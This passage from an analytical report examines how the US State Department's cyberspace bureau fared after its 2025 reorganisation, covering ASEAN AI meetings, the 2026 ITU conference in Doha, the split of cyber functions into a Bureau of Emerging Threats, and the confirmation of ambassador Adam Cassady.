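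The bureau had no confirmed ambassador during any of these meetings, which may partly explain why it was less prominent. Presidents also like to send their own people to large summits, as Biden did when he sent Harris to Bletchley Park. That preference does not explain Geneva, where the United States took part only at the working level and its speaker still came from the White House science office, not the State Department.

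Even within the State Department, much of the new AI diplomacy happens outside the bureau. The department coordinates Pax Silica, and after the June summit its Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs advertised grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. The money comes from the CHIPS Act's international technology fund, which had also paid for some of the cyberspace bureau's work.

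### Southeast Asia

The bureau's clearest AI role since Fick left has been with ASEAN. Russ Headlee, its senior bureau official before Cassady's confirmation, went to Hanoi in January 2026 for the annual meeting of ASEAN's digital ministers. The agenda included wider use of AI, online scams and cyber resilience, according to Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026). ASEAN reported that Headlee also met its secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, who praised the United States for sharing its knowledge of digital infrastructure and emerging technologies. Such praise is normal in official accounts, and this one lists no new commitments.

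On 20 May the United States held its first meeting devoted to AI with ASEAN ministers, alongside a technology conference in Singapore. VietnamPlus (2026), citing the State Department, reported that Helberg hosted the meeting and Headlee moderated it. ASEAN's digital ministers and executives from American companies took part.

The ministers and companies discussed cooperation on developing and governing AI, including how the American export programme could support ASEAN countries as they write their own AI policies, according to VOV World. This is a good example of the Trump administration's preference for influencing other countries' rules directly, while selling them the technology, over negotiating common rules at the UN. Fick's bureau had also worked with ASEAN and American companies, but it was trying to bring countries into a shared code. Headlee was visible at the Singapore meeting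 as its moderator, but he was supporting Helberg, who outranked him.

### The ITU conference in Doha

The administration objects to global governance but still competes for influence at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications standards and radio spectrum. Koh (2026), who led the American delegation to the agency's 2019 radio conference, says in *Written Testimony of Grace Koh* that spectrum and satellite orbits "follow the laws of physics rather than the jurisdictional boundaries of national governments". Countries that do not coordinate their use of spectrum interfere with one another's signals, so the United States would find it hard to do without a body like the ITU.

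The ITU holds a plenipotentiary conference, its highest decision-making meeting, every four years. At the most recent one, in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, member states re-elected the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin as secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham (2026) in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. She had no opponent, so the size of the majority is weak evidence of how well the United States campaigned. The United States and China both won seats on the ITU's Council, which controls the budget, and on the board that settles disputes over radio spectrum.

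Several parts of the government supported her candidacy. The note published by the ITU shows that the American mission in Geneva submitted the nomination with a letter from Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Commissioner Trusty (2025) of the Federal Communications Commission endorsed her at an ITU development conference and said the United States wanted the agency to keep to its "core mandates". Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, backed her in February 2026 and said the United States would resist any attempt to turn the ITU into an internet regulator, according to Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026).

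It is unclear who led the American delegation in Doha. Cassady had been confirmed as ambassador three months earlier, so he could have led it, but the campaign was under way well before he arrived. The law lets the bureau's head lead diplomacy on technical standards but does not assign ITU conferences to that person. A bill introduced in April by Representative Julie Johnson of Texas, the U.S. House of Representatives' *USA 6G Global Leadership Act* (2026), would have the ambassador lead the diplomacy before Doha and before the next radio conference, in 2027. Johnson evidently thought the law needed to state this responsibility explicitly. The ambassador would also coordinate with Commerce, consult American companies, promote candidates for ITU posts and brief Congress every quarter.

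Bogdan-Martin works for all the ITU's members, so her re-election does not give Washington control over the agency. In July she had helped launch its AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Anthropic. The administration supported her despite opposing global AI governance, perhaps because technical standards can help American companies sell compatible products abroad without requiring countries to regulate AI in any particular way.

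Cassady had made a similar argument at his Senate hearing in April. In *Statement of Adam Cassady* (2026), he said the bureau works to ensure that international standards reflect democratic values and free enterprise. He warned that if others write the standards without regard for American values, "we risk ceding strategic ground". This resembles Fick's argument about filling the void, but Cassady applied it to standards and did not mention the UN's work on AI.

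At a conference in Doha, governments made AI standards for security and interoperability one of the ITU's priorities for the next four years. Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the final documents, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The other priorities included stronger undersea cable networks, cheaper internet access and technical training in developing countries. Engineers and officials still have to agree on the AI standards themselves.

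The conference also considered proposals that could extend the ITU's role in running the internet. Just before it opened, a group of African countries proposed changing how the agency reviews its treaty on international telecommunications, as CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported. Other proposals covered the security of the domain name system, which matches website names to addresses. The United States has long wanted governments to share the running of the internet with companies, engineers and civil society, while Russia and China have favoured more government control.

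Fiona Alexander, a former US official who managed the government's withdrawal from overseeing the domain name system, thought that open fights over the subject were fading. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) wrote that the elections had left democratic countries in charge of the agency, with Europe and the Trump administration cooperating. But she wrote this a week before the conference ended, and the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what governments had decided about the internet proposals. The next large test of American diplomacy at the agency will be the 2027 radio conference, which China is hosting in Shanghai.

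## How the 2025 reorganisation changed the bureau and who has led it since

By the time Headlee represented the bureau in Hanoi and Singapore, it was much smaller than when Fick left in January 2025. The State Department had moved the bureau's cybersecurity diplomats to another bureau, nearly closed its digital freedom office and made the bureau report to a lower-ranking official.

### From the April plan to the July cuts

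Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a department-wide reorganisation on 22 April 2025. The bureau would leave the deputy secretary's office and report to the under secretary for economic growth, according to DiMolfetta in *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorganization*. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats, on the arms control side of the department, would work on cybersecurity and AI. The plan did not include S/TECH, the special envoy's office that had led on AI.

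Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, called the new reporting line a demotion. Most State Department bureaus report to an under secretary, so Rubio was ending an exception. But Congress had written that exception into law, and it was supposed to give cyber issues priority inside the department.

For a few months, it still seemed that the bureau might gain from the reorganisation. A former official told Nextgov/FCW, in *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements*, that the department had intended to make it a larger science and technology bureau. It was to take in staff from S/TECH and the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, including AI specialists and quantum computing scientists with doctorates.

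A district court had blocked the department's layoffs, but the Supreme Court lifted the block in July, and on the 11th the department cut about 1,350 positions. It fired all five civil servants in S/TECH and largely eliminated the science office, so most of the expected specialists never joined the bureau.

The bureau lost between nine and eleven people, according to Eric Geller's July 2025 report in Cybersecurity Dive. Five were from the eight-person team that handled relations with particular countries and regions, and two were from the strategy office. Liesyl Franz, the deputy assistant secretary for international cyberspace security, also received a termination notice but could appeal. The total loss was larger because other staff had already accepted offers of early retirement or deferred resignation.

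The department also removed Jennifer Bachus, who had been running the bureau again since Fick left, and reassigned her. The week after the firings, she told her staff that she would be gone within days.

### Where each part went

Geller's sources described a bureau divided among several senior officials. The table lists the changes they reported, with staff numbers from GAO's 2024 report.

| Part of the bureau | Main work | Staff in 2024 report | Position after July 2025 |
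|---|---|---|---|
| International Cyberspace Security | Responses to cyberattacks; rules for how states behave in cyberspace | 37 | Moved to the Bureau of Emerging Threats |
| International Information and Communications Policy | Telecommunications, internet governance, technical standards | 37 | Stayed in the bureau |
| Digital Freedom | Human rights online | 6 | Closed in effect; many staff went to the under secretary for public diplomacy |
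| Foreign aid team | Cyber aid to other countries | – | Stayed in the bureau |
| Strategy and communications team | Planning, press, relations with Congress | – | Moved to the economic under secretary's personal staff |

According to GAO's figures, the two policy units that left had 43 of the 80 people in the bureau's policy units. The telecommunications unit stayed but also lost staff. The regional team that lost five people seems to have been part of that unit, based on Nextgov/FCW's description of the larger office that housed the team.

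### The mismatch with the law

Rubio probably had the power to change the bureau's reporting line, provided he first sent Congress the written justification that the law requires. Cybersecurity Dive's two reports do not mention such a document, so it is unclear whether he sent one. The first report noted that Congress must by law approve any restructuring.

The ambassador's duties are harder to reconcile with the new structure. By law, the ambassador is the department's principal cyberspace official and leads its cyber diplomacy. But in March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Bureau of Emerging Threats leads the department's efforts against national security threats in cyberspace, "alongside" the cyberspace bureau. His testimony, DiNanno (2026), *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at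 the State Department*, does not explain how the two bureaus would share that lead.

If an ally suffers a serious cyberattack, the ambassador by law advises the Secretary and coordinates with foreign governments. But the diplomats who used to do this work now answer to DiNanno, while the team that manages aid for recovery still works for the ambassador, who answers to the economic under secretary. Under Biden, Fick could have settled a disagreement between the two groups himself. Now the lowest-ranking official with authority over both is the deputy secretary, to whom the whole bureau used to report.

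The law also still requires the ambassador to protect human rights online, but the office that did this work effectively no longer exists, and many of its staff now work for a different under secretary.

Chris Painter, who led the department's cyber diplomacy from 2011 to 2017, said the changes were the opposite of what Congress had mandated. The CyberScoop opinion article *By gutting its cyber staff, State Department ignores congressional directives* made the same argument and urged Congress to put the bureau back together. It said Rubio had voted for the Cyber Diplomacy Act as a senator, presumably meaning the defence authorization act, which included some of that bill's language. Both make a good case that the reorganisation goes against the law's purpose, but neither shows that it breaks a specific provision, because the law's list of duties does not say which units the bureau must have.

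Some members of Congress wanted to strengthen the bureau. A week after Rubio's announcement, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the bureau's work, at which Love-Grayer testified for GAO and members of both parties expressed support. The subcommittee's staff then began drafting provisions to reinforce the bureau's mandate as part of a bill reauthorizing the State Department. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, planned to bring that bill to the House floor at the end of September 2025. In August 2026, reporters still described the bureau as split. Representative Johnson's bill of April 2026 addresses a separate issue and would add to the ambassador's duties at the ITU.

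### The department's case

In July 2025 a State Department spokesperson said the reorganisation would make the department more accountable, accessible and transparent. The spokesperson also said that many of the offices it was closing had outlived their purpose, strayed from it or duplicated others. In that statement, the spokesperson gave no specific reason for dividing the cyberspace bureau.

The complaint about duplication had some basis, since the bureau's work had overlapped with S/TECH's. Closing S/TECH removed that overlap, but the department then gave the Bureau of Emerging Threats the lead on AI-related threats to national security and a role in protecting undersea cables. The cyberspace bureau kept technical standards and trusted telecommunications suppliers. The two bureaus' subjects are close enough that new overlaps seem likely.

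DiNanno defended the reorganisation at greater length. His part of the department now has five bureaus, and he said that uniting its security work would end fragmented efforts. He also said the department had failed to anticipate or respond to how adversaries could use new technology against the United States, and that the Bureau of Emerging Threats would close this gap. The same reorganisation merged ISN, which had handled export-control diplomacy, into a new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation.

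That is unfair to the old bureau. Fick had confronted Chinese officials over intrusions into American infrastructure, and his staff had helped Albania and Costa Rica recover from attacks. DiNanno's argument is stronger on subjects Fick's bureau did not cover, such as space security. In that area, the new bureau tries to stop China from using infrastructure in other countries to gain a military advantage.

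The department formally launched the Bureau of Emerging Threats in March 2026, about eight months after the July changes, and notified Congress at the same time, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. Its five offices cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure security, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. Anny Vu, a career diplomat who had recently run the American embassy in Beijing, leads the bureau. teiss' *US government launches new bureau to track cyber threats* names two other senior officials, whose previous posts were in public diplomacy in Madrid and in policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan.

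Two people from the security industry gave mixed verdicts on the new bureau in Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs approved of putting it under the arms control under secretary because this brought cyber, AI and space into the same strategic discussion as nuclear and conventional weapons. But he doubted that diplomats could keep up with such fast-moving conflicts. A board member of the security firm Xcape expected the new leaders to produce sanctions and treaties at first because they were trained as diplomats. The department had not disclosed the bureau's budget or staffing, Computer Weekly noted, so it was hard to tell how much the bureau could do.

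### The critics' case

Painter objected mainly that cyber and digital issues depend on one another, so separate teams with separate bosses would fight over responsibilities and make worse policy. He said other governments and companies had valued having a single point of contact at the State Department. He had seen divided responsibility as coordinator, when other bureaus kept control of internet governance and internet freedom.

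Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations also expected turf battles, which he said the bureau had been created partly to prevent. He sees countering threats and building secure digital systems as reinforcing each other. For instance, a country that buys its network equipment from a supplier it can trust may have fewer intrusions to respond to.

The department itself had recognised this danger in its 2018 slides. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the first Trump administration's plan would still have put a security-only cyber bureau under the under secretary for arms control. The 2025 reorganisation produced much the same division, and DiNanno did not address the 2018 warning in his testimony.

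The Bureau of Emerging Threats also combines subjects that some experts wanted to keep apart. Before the cyberspace bureau existed, the think tank Fick once ran argued for a single bureau for cyberspace policy, with emerging technologies left to the bureaus that already handled them, because the two posed different kinds of problems (CNAS, 2021). One of Geller's sources said that cybersecurity is hardly an emerging issue.

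OODA Loop's commentary *What Does Restructuring State’s Cyber Program Mean for the U.S. Cyber Plan* expressed doubt that much was at stake in the changes. It argued that if cyber diplomacy worked well, UN groups would have made more progress on rules for state behaviour, and the world would have had a cybercrime treaty years ago. Diplomacy may be too slow for the subject. Fick might have agreed in part, since he doubted that agreed rules would deter adversaries. This is a reason to expect little from UN talks, but it doesn't justify dividing the staff. It also doesn't apply well to aid, since the bureau had set up a way to get experts to a partner country in as little as two days, according to the CyberScoop article.

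### What has happened since

The most worrying reports came from inside the bureau in July 2025, when one person told Geller that the work had "ground to a halt" and that morale had never been worse. The sources were anonymous and spoke within days of the firings, so their accounts are better evidence of the immediate shock than of the lasting effect. The bureau later resumed at least some of its work, including the meetings with ASEAN ministers in 2026.

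The American presence in cyber diplomacy appears to have weakened. David Koh, who heads Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, told a conference in Washington that "almost no one from the U.S. administration came" to the annual gathering of an international cyber initiative with 74 members. *Cyber Conundrum* (2026) reports that the United States had usually sent a large delegation. The gathering took place outside Washington for the first time in five years, which may explain some of the drop. Koh was also talking about the whole administration, so the State Department split can be only part of the reason.

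The new bureau has few public results on cybersecurity so far. DiNanno's one concrete example of its work was an inspection of a Chinese research station in Antarctica, the first American inspection there since 2012. The bureau had only just formally launched, so it was too early to expect much. But Inside Cybersecurity's *Ex-cyber diplomat* (2026) reported that month that a former cyber diplomat was warning the bureau might conflict with the existing structure.

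None of this shows whether Painter was right about coordination. The best test would be to compare the American response to a major attack on an ally with the earlier help for Albania and Costa Rica. Even then, the effects of the split would be hard to separate from those of the cuts to foreign aid. The closure of the US Agency for International Development, aid freezes and billions of dollars in cancelled funding had left it unclear how much money the bureau would have for such help.

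### Russ Headlee

The bureau had no leader for a time after Bachus left. Headlee was in charge by January 2026, when he went to Hanoi. Like Bachus, he is a career diplomat and had the title of senior bureau official. International Telecoms Week's biography, *Russell Headlee*, lists postings in Israel, Iraq and Thailand, and jobs in Washington on macroeconomics, China, Jordan and Lebanon. He had also been on Rubio's policy planning staff.

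Just before taking over the bureau, Headlee was acting chief of staff to the under secretary for economic affairs, who now oversees it. Having someone the under secretary already knew in charge probably helped fit the bureau into the economic side of the department. Headlee had less experience in cyber policy, judging by the posts in his biography.

### Cassady's nomination and confirmation

President Trump nominated Adam Cassady in early March 2026, more than a year after Fick left. Cassady was then the second-ranking official at NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. He had worked there on radio spectrum and federal broadband policy, including a $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband access, according to *Cyber Nominee Warns U.S. Could ‘Cede Strategic Ground’ on Digital Infrastructure* (Mackie, 2026). He had previously worked for over four years at the Federal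 Communications Commission, where he was chief of staff and legal adviser to Commissioner Nathan Simington.

Adam Cassady's boss at NTIA, Arielle Roth, called him "a tireless champion of America First technology leadership" (Roth (2026), in *Statement by Assistant Secretary Roth on the Nomination of Adam Cassady*). NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, later welcomed his confirmation and praised his expertise in spectrum. Neither is impartial, but both point to technology policy as his strength.

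The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved Cassady by 17 votes to 5 on 30 April. Matishak reported that all five votes against came from Democrats, though the committee's senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, voted for him. The committee advanced Fick's nomination more easily in 2022, by a bipartisan voice vote, according to The Record's *Senate committee advances Fick nomination as State Department’s top cyber diplomat*.

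On 7 August the full Senate confirmed Cassady by 51 votes to 47. The single vote covered more than 70 nominees, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. The committee vote is better evidence and suggests moderate support from both parties.

### Cassady's aims and Fick's

Cassady's opening statement to the committee was mostly about economics. "Economic security is national security," he said, and he compared undersea cables, data centres, semiconductors and satellites to the sea lanes and energy routes of earlier eras. He wanted countries to buy from trusted suppliers and keep their digital markets open to foreign companies. He therefore opposed regulations that discriminate against those companies and opposed arbitrary data localization rules, which require companies to keep data inside a country's borders.

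Much of this is similar to what Fick promoted, including trusted suppliers, undersea cables and coalitions of partners. Some of the wording is also close. The first action area in the U.S. State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) is to build an "open, inclusive, secure, and resilient" digital ecosystem. Cassady called for "secure, resilient, and open" digital ecosystems, omitting "inclusive".

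The two men differ more in the topics they cover. The 2024 strategy has separate sections on cyberattacks, threats to digital freedom and working with civil society. Cassady defended free speech and complained of foreign censorship, but he did not mention human rights more broadly, civil society or how to respond to cyberattacks. The department had already moved or closed the units responsible for most of that work, so these omissions may reflect the job he was being offered as much as his own priorities.

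Fick also put more effort into countries that had not taken sides. In February 2023 he urged Americans to tone down their rhetoric about China and Russia on technology to improve relations with such countries, according to The Washington Times (2023). In his opening statement, Cassady spoke of coalitions of partners who share the American commitment to open and secure systems, which leaves less room for undecided countries. But an opening statement is short, and he may well be more flexible in practice.

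Cassady's background in telecommunications policy suits the bureau as it now is, because its main remaining unit works on telecommunications. Fick, who came from a cybersecurity company, led the bureau when it had a large cybersecurity division. Cassady is less obviously prepared for the wider role that the law still gives him.

### Cassady in office

When the Senate confirmed Cassady, his remit under the new structure was "not entirely clear", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026), and Matishak questioned how much influence he would have. Cassady had not clarified this at his hearing, where his opening statement described the bureau's role as central but did not mention the Bureau of Emerging Threats, which the department had launched only weeks earlier.

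There is very little public reporting on what Cassady has done since August. By 24 August NTIA, his former agency, had promoted its top spectrum adviser, Tricia Paoletta, to his old post, as the United States prepared for major international negotiations over satellite and wireless spectrum (Casper (2026), in *NTIA’s Top Spectrum Adviser Elevated to Principal Deputy*). Those negotiations are close to Cassady's expertise, and he will have to share the work on them with NTIA.
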